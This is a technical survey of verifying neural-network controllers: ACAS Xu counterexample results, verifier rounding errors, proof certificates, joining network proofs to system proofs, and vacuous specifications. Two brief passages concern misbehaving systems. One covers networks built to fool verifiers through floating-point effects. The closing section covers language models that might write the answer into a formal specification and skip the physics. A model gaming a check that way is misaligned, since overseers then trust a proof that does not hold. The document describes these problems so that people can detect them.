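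The safe region depends on how quickly an aircraft can respond. In Teuber and colleagues' version of the model, a pilot who follows an ordinary advisory accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the required speed. When the advisory is to "strengthen" a climb or descent, the minimum is a third of gravity. Suppose an aircraft is flying level and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). At the minimum acceleration, the aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach that speed and about 5.5 seconds in total to gain 100 feet. If the other aircraft is at the same height and arrives sooner than that, the advisory comes too late to create 100 feet of separation.

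Other researchers trained neural networks to represent the collision-avoidance strategy more compactly. They used a separate network for each previous advisory. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLUs and chooses among nine possible advisories. Teuber and colleagues checked the networks against the envelope and invariant from Jeannin and colleagues, for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. Their queries contained up to 112 different conditions, nested up to nine levels deep.

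| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
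| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The number of regions does not measure how unsafe a network is, because regions differ in size. Finding one counterexample took between 2 and 83 minutes, much less time than finding them all. For the "do not climb" network, the linear bounds alone produced false alarms, and only the exact check in the last step could prove it safe.

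In one counterexample, the aircraft has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises the pilot to reverse and descend at the same rate, and six seconds later the two aircraft have a near mid-air collision. Such a reversal is dangerous because the aircraft takes several seconds to get below its original height. An aircraft climbing at 25 feet per second and accelerating downwards at a third of gravity keeps rising for more than two seconds. It returns to its original height after about 4.7 seconds and is only about 34 feet lower after six.

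The two "safe" results cover only advisories given between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible collision. They also leave out "clear of conflict", so a network that wrongly gave the all-clear would still pass. An encounter can involve several advisories in a row. Once the "do not climb" network has issued a different advisory, another network chooses the next one, and six of the eight networks are unsafe. Proving the whole system safe would require fixing those six or showing that the two safe networks never hand over to them in a dangerous state.

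When Teuber and colleagues allowed the other aircraft to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed. This line of work is generally weak in how it models the other aircraft's behaviour. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer criticize existing analyses for severely restricting the other aircraft's manoeuvres. They instead treat the encounter as a game, which accounts for the other aircraft's unpredictable decisions.

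### How reachability tools compare

VerSAILLE requires someone to supply a proved envelope and its invariant. CESAR can synthesize some envelopes automatically, but the one for ACAS X took a team of specialists. Closed-loop reachability tools, which analyze the network and the physical motion together, need neither an envelope nor an invariant.

Teuber and colleagues tried four such tools on the cruise-control problem, using only 0.009% of the states that NCubeV had covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove the system safe for 0.1 seconds, which is a single control cycle. The other three, JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR, gave no definite answer in any of the configurations tried.

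They also tried to get a result from NNV that holds for unlimited time, by using it to try to prove that no trajectory leaves the invariant. NNV does not accept curved regions, so they had to approximate the invariant with straight-edged ones. An approximation larger than the invariant contains states from which a crash is unavoidable, so the proof must fail. A smaller one leaves out the states near the edge, where a wrong decision is most likely to matter. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" the original network over a range of gaps in which the network had known counterexamples. NNV's result was correct for the states it checked, but these no longer included the ones where the network failed.

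This comparison comes from the developers of one of the competing tools, and it leaves out the work of finding and proving the envelope. The reachability tools also date from a 2022 competition and have developed since. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers five tools that attempted 12 benchmarks, and the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of the next round. Better tools may well handle this example for longer than 0.1 seconds. But Daggitt and colleagues (2026) still describe the guarantees of such tools as usually limited in time, with performance that falls rapidly as the system becomes more complex or the period longer.

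| | VerSAILLE with NCubeV | Closed-loop reachability |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer supplies | a proved envelope, its invariant and the range of each variable | differential equations, starting states and a time limit |
| What success means | safe for unlimited time while the variables stay in range | usually, safe for the chosen time from the chosen states |
| What failure means | a list of regions where the network leaves the envelope | often only that the approximation was too coarse |
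| After retraining the network | repeat only the network check | repeat the whole analysis |

Reachability analysis suits brief manoeuvres that have no known invariant. Proving an envelope takes more effort at first, but the proof can be reused for every later version of the network.

A third approach is to have a program learn the invariant, usually as a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes this as a complementary way to get beyond limited-time results. Checking a learned certificate, like checking a dL monitor, is difficult because it leads to nonlinear questions about a network. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues knew of no comparable unlimited-time proof for a network with more than 30 neurons.

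The largest networks verified in the NCubeV work were the collision-avoidance ones, with 270 ReLUs. Networks in the reachability competitions are similar in size, typically with tens to hundreds of neurons. Some verifiers can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only a tiny neighbourhood around one input, such as all the images that differ slightly from a given photograph. A proof for a controller has to cover every state in the invariant. The number of inputs limits the method even more than the number of neurons does, because NCubeV's exact check can take doubly exponential time in the number of inputs. The method therefore suits a network that reads a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed, but not one that steers directly from camera images.

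## Who checks the network verifier and joins the two proofs?

VerSAILLE's guarantee for a neural network holds only if the network verifier is sound and checked the condition that the dL theorem needs.

### How a "verified" network can still be unsafe

Network verifiers are large programs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes all of them as prone to programming errors and numerical imprecision, and describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible.

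Most verifiers compute with rounded numbers, and rounding errors alone can make their results wrong. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied claims of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change how the network classifies it. For an already trained network, they found inputs that contradicted the claims of a complete verifier, which is supposed to prove or disprove every property it checks. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

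A verifier without such errors can still reach a conclusion about the wrong object. It normally analyses a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network in the car rounds after every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate this with short sums:

| Sum | Arithmetic | Result |
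|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | 64-bit, rounding down | 0 |
| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | 64-bit, rounding down | 1 |
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 32-bit | 0 |
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 64-bit | 1 |

Hardware that adds numbers in parallel may change the order of the additions from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for the real-number network can be unsound for the deployed one. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on where they run, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed behaviour correctly. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier does not help, because it only makes the analysis of the real-number network more accurate.

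Those networks were designed to deceive, so they mainly matter when a network comes from an untrusted supplier. With an honestly trained controller, the concern is ordinary rounding, and its effect depends on the network's margin in the monitor's test. Suppose rounding can change the output for the car on a line by up to 0.001 metres per second. With T = 0.5, the network v = −ReLU(p) has a margin of 0.5p, so within a millimetre of the wall the error could use up the whole margin. The network v = −ReLU(p − 0.1) is less sensitive because it outputs exactly 0 near the wall, even with rounding, and farther out its margin is more than 0.1 metres.

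An engineer who knows a bound on the rounding error can therefore use the verifier to prove the condition with a margin of that size. The bound is difficult to find. VeriPhy uses interval arithmetic to find it for a monitor's short formula, but a network performs thousands of operations. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic bounds a deployed sum correctly if the analyst knows which orders of addition give the extreme results. They also mention an alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known bound.

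Errors can also come from the file that stores the network. Most verifiers read networks in an exchange format called ONNX, which Cordeiro and colleagues criticize for having no formal semantics. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, a common operation in image networks, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. A verifier and the software in the car could therefore interpret the same file differently.

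### A certificate for "no counterexample"

If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. A report that no counterexample exists covers infinitely many inputs, so it needs other evidence. For linear conditions, a short list of numbers is enough to prove the claim.

Take the controller v = −p and positions of at least 1 metre. It fails the monitor's test only if p + 0.5v ≤ 0, which here means 0.5p ≤ 0. A counterexample would have to satisfy both

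−p ≤ −1 and 0.5p ≤ 0.

Multiplying the second inequality by 2 and adding the first gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so there is no counterexample. The multipliers 1 and 2 form a Farkas certificate. By the Farkas lemma, every finite system of linear inequalities that has no solution has such a certificate. The checker only has to multiply and add, as with the sum-of-squares witnesses for real arithmetic.

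Marabou, a widely used network verifier, produces certificates based on this lemma. It gives every neuron an equation and every variable a range. Desmartin and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₂ − x₁, y = 2·ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁)

They ask whether the output y can lie between 4 and 5. Write f₁ and f₂ for the two ReLU values. From the input ranges, f₁ lies between 0 and 3, and f₂ between 0 and 1. The output equation says that

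2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0.

With y at least 4, the left side is at most 2·1 − 0 − 4 = −2, so it cannot be 0. The certificate has one multiplier for each of the three equations, and (0, 0, 1) works here because the output equation is enough by itself. In general, the checker adds up the multiplied equations, substitutes the range endpoints that make the sum largest, and confirms that the result is negative.

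A slightly inaccurate certificate often works too. With the multipliers (0.001, 0, 1), the largest possible value is −1.997 instead of −2, which is still a contradiction. Marabou can therefore search with fast, rounded arithmetic, as long as the checker computes exactly.

The ReLUs make larger proofs more complicated. Suppose we ask whether y can lie between 1.5 and 5. The ranges alone allow values up to 2, so they do not rule this out. Marabou then splits the problem into cases according to whether each neuron is active (its ReLU passes the value through) or inactive (its ReLU outputs 0).

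| Case | Formula for y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|
| Second neuron inactive | −f₁ | 0 |
| Both neurons active | x₂ − 4x₁ | 1 |
| First inactive, second active | 2(x₂ − x₁), where 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5. The complete certificate is a tree of splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker also has to confirm that every split covers both possibilities and that any narrower range used along the way is justified. A tree that left out one row of the table would not prove the claim, even if the other rows were correct. Large networks can need very large trees.

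### From a C++ checker to a proved one

The first checker for Marabou's certificates was a C++ program, much simpler than Marabou because it did not have to search for anything. But it had no correctness proof, and it used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could in principle make a slightly positive sum look negative.

Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover that computes with exact numbers. Its users can write programs and prove properties of them in the same language, a subset of OCaml. An earlier paper, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes how the checker reads a proof from a file and rebuilds the tree. The datatypes rule out some malformed trees, and the extracted OCaml program keeps the exact arithmetic.

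The 2024 version has what Desmartin and colleagues call a certified core. They proved in Imandra that if a list of multipliers passes the check, the linear equations have no solution within the given ranges, and neither does the corresponding query about the network. To their knowledge, this was the first checker for network verification with such a proof. They also proved several properties of the code that handles the tree, but left a proof of the complete checker for later.

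Desmartin and colleagues compared their checker with the C++ checker and found, as they expected, that exactness makes theirs more reliable but less scalable. They hope to narrow the gap with better data structures. Their checker supports networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs. They say the approach can be extended to any piecewise-linear activation function, which excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

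Few verifiers produce such evidence. In 2023, the developers of the Imandra checker knew of none besides Marabou, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) still lists more certified verifiers as a goal. NCubeV uses the verifier nnenum and Z3, so Marabou's certificates do not cover its results on cruise control and aircraft. Nor could they cover its nonlinear conditions, because they rely on the Farkas lemma, which applies to linear conditions.

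A certificate also proves only that the equations supplied with it have no solution. If Marabou misread the network's file, the checker could accept a valid proof about a different network.

### Proving the bounding rules once

Many verifiers bound a network's outputs without searching through cases. They start from the input ranges and apply a rule to each operation in turn to bound its result. If every rule is sound, the final bounds contain every possible output. A wrong rule can affect any network, so it makes sense to prove each rule sound once instead of checking every answer.

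DeepPoly, a popular method of this kind, gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound, along with linear formulas that bound it in terms of other neurons. If the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, DeepPoly bounds the output above by the straight line

(u/(u − l))·x − ul/(u − l).

For the second neuron of the toy network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the line is 0.5x + 0.5. It meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. If a programmer got the last sign wrong, the line would be 0.5x − 0.5, which gives an upper bound of −0.5 at x = 0, where the ReLU is 0.

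Researchers normally prove these rules on paper. Programmers then change them to make a verifier faster or more precise, and the original proof may no longer apply. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automate the proofs with a tool called ProveSound. A developer writes the rules in a small language, ConstraintFlow, and states what the bounds are supposed to mean. ProveSound then does the following for each rule:

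1. It creates a symbolic network, which contains only the neurons that the rule uses and has unknown numbers for their values and bounds.
2. It assumes that the bounds on the rule's inputs are correct, and that the output neuron computes what its operation should, such as a ReLU.
3. It applies the rule symbolically to get the new bounds.
4. It asks Z3 whether the output could ever lie outside them.

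If Z3 finds no such case, the rule is sound for every network within the size limits, because the symbolic network can stand for the relevant part of any of them. These limits restrict the number of neurons in a layer but not the number of layers. Singh and colleagues reported results for layers of 2,048 neurons and tested how the running time grows for layers of up to 8,192 neurons, which can have more than 64 million weights. For pooling operations, which combine a small group of neurons, the limit was 10.

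ProveSound was applied to seven existing methods, including DeepPoly and CROWN, and to new variants. One variant traces its linear formulas back through only two layers, which is faster but less precise than going back to the inputs. ProveSound was also tested on methods with random, automatically inserted errors to see whether it detects unsound rules.

Several things remain unproved:

- **The verifier's code.** Singh and colleagues prove the rules as written in ConstraintFlow. Libraries such as ERAN and auto_LiRPA implement similar rules in large general-purpose programs, which may contain other mistakes.
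- **Rounding.** The proofs use real arithmetic, so they do not cover rounding in the verifier or in the deployed network.
- **Smooth activation functions.** Developers can write rules for the sigmoid and tanh, but Singh and colleagues leave them out because checking them may be undecidable.
- **Z3's answers.** ProveSound accepts Z3's "no counterexample" without a certificate.

Some rules also contain a loop, such as one that traces a formula back through the layers, and the developer has to supply an invariant for it. Because ProveSound checks the invariant before using it, a poor invariant cannot make an unsound rule pass, though it can make the proof of a sound rule fail.

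### One condition in two languages

A sound verifier may still have checked the wrong condition. The system proof uses named physical quantities, such as a distance in metres, while a verifier's query usually has numbered inputs, often rescaled to a range such as −1 to 1. In VNN-LIB, the standard query language, users must also negate the condition by hand, because the verifier searches for a violation.

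Komendantskaya's example of one car following another shows how easily the two sides can become inconsistent. The hybrid program calls the network as f(v, p), with the relative speed first, while the verifier's condition is about f(p, v), with the distance first. This does no harm in a short overview paper, but a verifier given the condition literally would check the network with its inputs swapped.

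Daggitt and colleagues say they know of only one earlier work that combined a network proof with a system proof in this way, by Teuber and colleagues, who joined the results of NCubeV and KeYmaera X on paper. Daggitt and colleagues instead generate the inputs to both proofs from one specification, using Vehicle, a specification language with a compiler. The engineer declares the network's inputs and outputs and writes the condition once. Vehicle can turn this condition into a training objective, queries for Marabou, and definitions for a theorem prover. It also stores Marabou's result with a hash of the network's file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

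They keep this language outside the provers because the provers cannot handle realistic networks. PyTorch, a popular library for training networks, has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra supported only three.

### The car in a crosswind

In each step of the crosswind example, the wind changes by d, which is at most 1 in either direction. The car then moves by its velocity plus the wind, and a sensor reads its position. The velocity for the next step is the current velocity plus the controller's output.

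Let x₀ and x₁ be the current and previous sensor readings, with errors r₀ and r₁ of at most 0.25 each. The network's condition, rearranged, says that its output is x₁ − 2x₀ + e, where e is strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. If we substitute this into the equations of motion, the old positions, the velocity and the wind speed cancel out, and we get

next position = d + e + r₁ − 2r₀.

The size of the right-hand side is less than 1 + 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3, so the car is always within 3 units of the middle of the road, and its next sensor reading is within 3.25. The network's condition covers exactly the readings up to 3.25, so it applies again in the next step.

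In all four provers that Daggitt and colleagues used for this example, the network is a function specified only by its type and the condition from Vehicle.

| Prover | How Marabou's result enters | Prover support for Vehicle's stored result | Numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | a result that Agda accepts after asking Vehicle | yes | fractions |
| Rocq | an axiom | yes | real numbers |
| Isabelle/HOL | an assumption attached to the theorems that use it | no | real numbers |
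| Imandra | an axiom | no | real numbers |

None of the four provers checks a proof of the condition. If Marabou is wrong, the theorem is still true but does not apply to the actual network. A condition that no function could meet would be worse, because stating it as an axiom would make every statement provable in that prover. The crosswind condition does not have this problem, since the function x₁ − 2x₀ meets it. Isabelle avoids the problem by keeping the condition as an explicit assumption.

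The generated files in the paper's appendix contain the kind of mismatch that Vehicle is meant to prevent. The network takes rescaled sensor readings as input. The Agda file rescales a reading x as (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file, as printed, has x + 4/8. Over the permitted readings, the Agda formula gives inputs between about 0.09 and 0.91, while the Rocq formula gives inputs from −2.75 to 3.75. If Marabou checked the network with the Agda formula, the Rocq axiom mostly concerns inputs that nobody verified.

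The missing brackets may be only a printing error. If they are also missing from Vehicle's actual output, the fault is probably in the last stage, which writes the prover's code as text. Daggitt and colleagues prove on paper that the translation into an intermediate form is sound, but their proof does not cover the last stage. They consider a mismatch in meaning between Vehicle and a prover possible but unlikely, because Vehicle's language is small.

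### The drug-delivery device

Their second example has continuous dynamics. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from a patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The goal is to keep the concentration from ever exceeding a safe limit. After a dose D, the concentration from that dose at time t is

D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

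where V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

The network's condition is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed the limit. The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next. When a new dose is given, the contribution from earlier doses can therefore only fall, so the total stays below the sum in the network's condition. The same argument applies to any number of doses.

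In the exported file, V is 10, the rates are 4.5 and 3.5, and the limit is 30. With these values, each unit of the drug adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration. At a concentration of 20, the network may give up to about 240 units.

Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, and verified it with Marabou. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses existing libraries for derivatives and limits. The exponentials at the peak are generally irrational, so Marabou uses fractions slightly above and below them, and Rocq proves that these bounds are correct.

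The condition had to be adapted for export because Marabou has limited support for strict inequalities. The exported version requires every dose to be greater than 0 and, once the concentration reaches 99% of the limit, less than 0.001. Read literally, these requirements do not imply the condition that the theorem assumes. At a concentration of exactly 30, the network still gives a positive dose, so the next peak is above 30 and the theorem's condition is false. The excess is at most about 0.00004, which is far too little to matter to a patient.

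### What the join still takes on trust

Both examples depend on Vehicle's compiler and on Marabou. The code that connects Vehicle to training and verification tools is about 60,000 lines of Haskell. Only part of that code can affect soundness, but as a whole it is much larger than the KeYmaera X kernel.

Marabou's certificates could remove some of this trust. Daggitt and colleagues want to import them into the provers, though neither Imandra nor Isabelle does this yet. Imandra is a natural first choice because the certificate checker already runs there. In Isabelle, an imported proof could replace the assumption about the network.

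KeYmaera X is not one of Vehicle's four provers, so an engineer who proves an envelope in it still has to join the two proofs by hand. She could instead use a formalization of dL in Isabelle or Rocq, but many dL envelopes contain curved conditions, like the one for cruise control, that Vehicle can express but Marabou cannot check. NCubeV can check them, but Vehicle cannot use it until NCubeV supports version 2.0 of VNN-LIB.

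## Does the theorem say what its readers take it to say?

If the kernel, the arithmetic solver and the network verifier have all worked correctly and the two proofs fit together, the theorem is true, but it may be much weaker than the engineer believes. The kernel can't detect this, because it only checks whether a formula follows from the axioms, and a formula that misstates the intended property may still follow from them.

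Mistakes that make a statement too strong are usually found, because the proof fails and someone looks for the reason. Mitsch's teaching notes, *Events and Delay*, contain an accidental example. One formula should require x ≤ max but is printed with l ≤ x ≤ r, which belongs to a later exercise. A prover would reject the formula because nothing in that model limits l and r. A mistake that makes a statement too weak makes it easier to prove, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

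### Why a program without runs is always safe

Platzer treats [program]property as equivalent to ¬⟨program⟩¬property, so the formula is true when no run of the program ends with the property false. If the program has no runs, the formula is therefore true for every property. For example, `[?false] p > 0` and `[?false] p ≤ 0` are both valid. An implication whose assumptions can never be true is also valid, whatever its conclusion. A proof is vacuous when it is correct but its assumptions or model exclude the cases that matter.

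The theorem about the car on a line was `T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0`. Here *init* stands for `T > 0 ∧ p > 0`. The table lists six faulty, weaker versions of the theorem, all of which are provable. For each version, the last column gives a formula that an engineer would expect to be true but that is false for that version.

| Fault | Faulty version | Formula that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
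| Contradictory assumptions | the assumptions also include p < 0 | `∃p ∃T (T > 0 ∧ p > 0 ∧ p < 0)` |
| Test that blocks every run | `ctrl` also requires `V ≤ v ≤ −V`, for a top speed V > 0 | `init ∧ V > 0 → ⟨ctrl⟩ true` |
| Domain constraint that contains the property | `plant` runs only while `t ≤ T ∧ p > 0` | `init → [v := *]⟨plant⟩ t = T` |
| Instant reaction | `ctrl` is `if p > 1 then v := −10 else v := 0`, and the motion is `{p' = v & p ≥ 1} ∪ {p' = v & p ≤ 1}` | `init → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0`, with the original plant and its clock |
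| Property checked only at the end | the program is `(v := −8; plant; ?t = T; v := 8; plant; ?t = T)*` | `init → [(v := −8; plant; v := 8; plant)*] p > 0` |
| Omitted harm | `ctrl` is `v := 0` | `init → ⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ p < 1` |

The first fault could arise if two engineers assumed the car was on opposite sides of the wall and someone combined their assumptions. The second could arise if someone swapped the signs in a speed limit that should read −V ≤ v ≤ V.

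To detect a blocked controller, we have to check the loop body. A loop may run zero times, so `⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ true` holds even if no speed ever passes the test. We have to prove `⟨ctrl⟩ true` for every state that satisfies the invariant, which means that some speed passes the test in each. With the correct limits this is true, because v = 0 always passes.

Experts also write models that get stuck. The last example in Mitsch's notes has a point that must stay between l and r. An earlier version used "if" statements to turn the point back when it was about to leave on either side. To allow more flexibility, Mitsch replaces these statements with a choice between two tests, but neither test covers a point that is not about to leave. With l = 0, r = 10, x = 5, v = 1 and T = 1, both tests fail and the point can never move. A proof of safety from that state is vacuous, and checking `⟨ctrl⟩ true`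 would have exposed the problem.

Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, warn about tests that nothing can pass, such as a² < 0. They recommend simple bounds that some value obviously satisfies, and a branch with no test, such as one that always lets the car brake.

### Physics that does the controller's work

In another of Mitsch's examples, the controller always sets the speed to 1,000 towards a limit that the point must not pass. The formula is still valid because the domain constraint keeps the point below the limit. With the same fault and a speed of −1,000, the car on a line would reach the wall from 2 metres away in 0.002 seconds, and the model would discard all motion after that. The check in the table fails because the clock cannot reach T.

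Another way to find this fault is to substitute a controller that is obviously wrong. Quesel and colleagues do this with a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed. When they replace the controller with one that always accelerates, the formula remains valid, so the original proof did not depend on the controller. They then change the model so that the car can exceed the set speed. The formula is still valid for the original controller, but no longer for the one that always accelerates.

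*Lecture Notes on Events & Delays* (Platzer, 2013) uses a bouncing ball to show that a vacuous proof can also hide a real control error. The ball must stay below height 5, and a paddle reverses its direction between heights 4 and 5. In the early models, the ball can fly past these heights before the controller runs. Adding h ≤ 5 to the domain constraint prevents this, but it makes the safety formula trivially valid because the model then excludes motion above 5. When that motion is included, the formula becomes false, because at height 5 the paddle can hit the ball down and then, before any time has passed, hit it back up. The corrected controller uses the paddle only when the ball is rising.

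Some domain constraints of this kind can be justified. *Reactions & Delays*, Platzer's slides for a later version of the lecture, treats the constraint that the ball stays above the ground as justifiable because the floor enforces it, but the constraint that the ball stays below 5 as questionable because only the controller could enforce it.

Splitting the motion into two regions restores the missing physics but can introduce the fourth fault in the table. The model interrupts the car exactly when it reaches p = 1, so the controller can stop it there even when it is moving at 10 metres per second. Platzer (2018), in *Events & Responses*, calls such designs hard or impossible to build because they need perfect event detection. If the controller runs every half-second, a car set to a velocity of −10 at p = 1.5 would reach −3.5 before the next decision. The version with a clock is provable if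 T is at most 0.1, so the failed proof also shows how fast the controller has to run.

### Harms that the property leaves out

In the fifth fault, a car that starts at p = 2 with T = 0.5 drives through the wall to −2 and returns to 2. Its position is positive at the end of every completed trip. The tests `?t = T` discard all runs that stop earlier, so the theorem doesn't cover the time the car spends beyond the wall. A dL model normally covers every moment of the motion, but not if an engineer adds a test after the motion or replaces the motion with a jump to its final position.

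The sixth faulty controller never moves. We need a liveness property to rule it out. Such a property requires the system to reach a goal, which here is a position within 1 metre of the wall. The original envelope passes this check. From p = 2, for example, the car can choose −3 and arrive at 0.5.

A formula with angle brackets means only that some run reaches the goal, but readers can easily take it to mean that every run does. In Ishii's example, a particle starts at distance 1 from the origin and circles it. The controller may choose any u ≤ 0, and the squared distance changes at a rate of 2u times its current value. Ishii describes the formula `Init → ⟨(ctrlE; plantE)*⟩ (x² + y² ≤ 1/4)` as the property that the particle "eventually reaches" the disk of radius 1/2. The formula is true because a negative u makes the particle spiral inwards. But the controller may also choose u = 0 every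 time, which keeps the particle at distance 1 forever.

For the same reason, a liveness proof about an envelope does not show that a particular network reaches the goal. The formula has to contain the network itself, as in `⟨(net; plant)*⟩ p < 1`. Starting from p = 2, the network v = −ReLU(p) satisfies this formula because it halves p in each full cycle, but a network that always outputs 0 does not, because p stays at 2.

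Angle brackets in dL also let the physics help the car, because the run that reaches the goal may have convenient durations. A hybrid game can give those choices to an opponent. In the notation of *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, a superscript d lets the opponent decide how long the motion lasts, and × lets the opponent decide how often the loop repeats:

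`init → ⟨(v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0); t := 0; {p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}^d)^×⟩ p > 0`

This means the controller can keep the car safe whatever the opponent does. A player who fails her own test loses, so a test that nothing can pass makes the formula false instead of vacuously true. The formula doesn't replace the original theorem, because it requires only one safe choice in each round, whereas the original requires every permitted choice to be safe. It also wouldn't catch a domain constraint that contains p > 0, because that constraint limits the opponent.

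In a liveness game, the opponent must not be able to make every motion last zero seconds, because then the car would never move. If each motion must last at least T/2 and the controller always chooses v = −p/(2T), the car covers between a quarter and half of the remaining distance per cycle. A car that starts 2 metres from the wall is then within 1 metre of it after at most three cycles.

Using a standard formula cannot reveal a harm that nobody has thought of. The car's envelope also permits it to move away from the wall at 1,000 metres per second, because the theorem covers nothing behind the car. Once someone thinks of a second wall at position L and tries to prove `[(ctrl; plant)*] p < L`, the proof fails and the omission becomes obvious.

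### Testing a specification

The easiest test is to check that the assumptions can all be true together, because the arithmetic solver can do it. The check should also cover the invariant and any symbolic parameters. Mitsch, for instance, noticed only after a counterexample that his moving point could have an interval of zero length.

An engineer can check the rest of the statement by deliberately breaking the model. For the car, the engineer could remove the controller's test, replace T by T/2 in that test, or strengthen the property to p > 1. All three proofs should fail. Quesel and colleagues removed the restriction on acceleration from a model of a car that must stop at a sign, and KeYmaera found a counterexample. The car starts 23 units before the sign at speed 986 and is 75.79 units past it after a tenth of a time unit. These values are unrealistic for a car, but they show that the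 model allows crashes.

Hardware engineers have automated this idea and call it vacuity detection. *LASA* (2025), on security properties for chips, gives the usual example. The property "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of a system that never sends requests. To find such cases, a tool replaces a part of the property with "true" and then with "false". If the result is the same both times, that part has no effect. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes a survey by Kupferman, who describes vacuity detection and coverage analysis as essentially the same method because both repeat the verification on an altered input.

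Some specifications contain a part that adds nothing, whatever the system does. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) discusses a requirement that within 10 seconds either the speed exceeds 100, or it exceeds 80 within a further 10 seconds. Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so the first alternative is redundant, and whoever wrote the requirement probably meant something else.

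Vacuity detection can be awkward to use. When Priya et al. (2021) applied it to C programs in *Verifying Verified Code*, they had to suppress some warnings about duplicated assertions. They had not resolved how it interacts with compilers that remove dead code.

An engineer can also prove consequences she already knows. If p = 2 and T = 0.5, then `[ctrl] v > −4` and `⟨ctrl; plant⟩ p = 0.5` should both hold. Simulating the model with randomly chosen permitted actions takes even less effort and quickly reveals a car that never moves or a clock that stops at the wall. A simulation may miss a fault that affects only a few states, so it does not replace the formulas in the table.

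Independent review is the best of these checks for finding harms that the specification omits. A reviewer who has not seen the original requirement could read the formula and list what it permits. For the car, the list should include standing still forever and driving away at any speed. The engineer can then decide whether either is acceptable.

### How often specifications are wrong

The most specific figure comes from hardware verification at IBM, where Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). They also reported that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

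The 20% figure summarizes experience with first attempts, not a controlled study or finished systems. But without vacuity detection, the tool would have reported success for all of these specifications, and the figure excludes other errors, such as omitted harms. There seems to be no comparable figure for dL models, which differ a good deal from chip designs, so the 20% is a reason to run the checks but doesn't estimate how many dL theorems are faulty.

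### Specifications written by language models

Language models can now write a formal model from a description in English. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 problems adapted from undergraduate physics. Three OpenAI models had to describe each situation in differential game logic. If the KeYmaera X parser rejected an answer, the language model could revise it up to three times.

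Kabra and colleagues measured faithfulness with two automatic checks. The first computes the conditions under which the game can be won and compares them with the known solution to the physics problem. The second requires the program to change at least a set number of variables, because a language model could otherwise write the solution directly into the winning condition and leave out the motion.

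One of their examples shows why the first check is necessary. A point covers half of a distance at speed v₀. It then travels at v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. Its average speed is

2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂).

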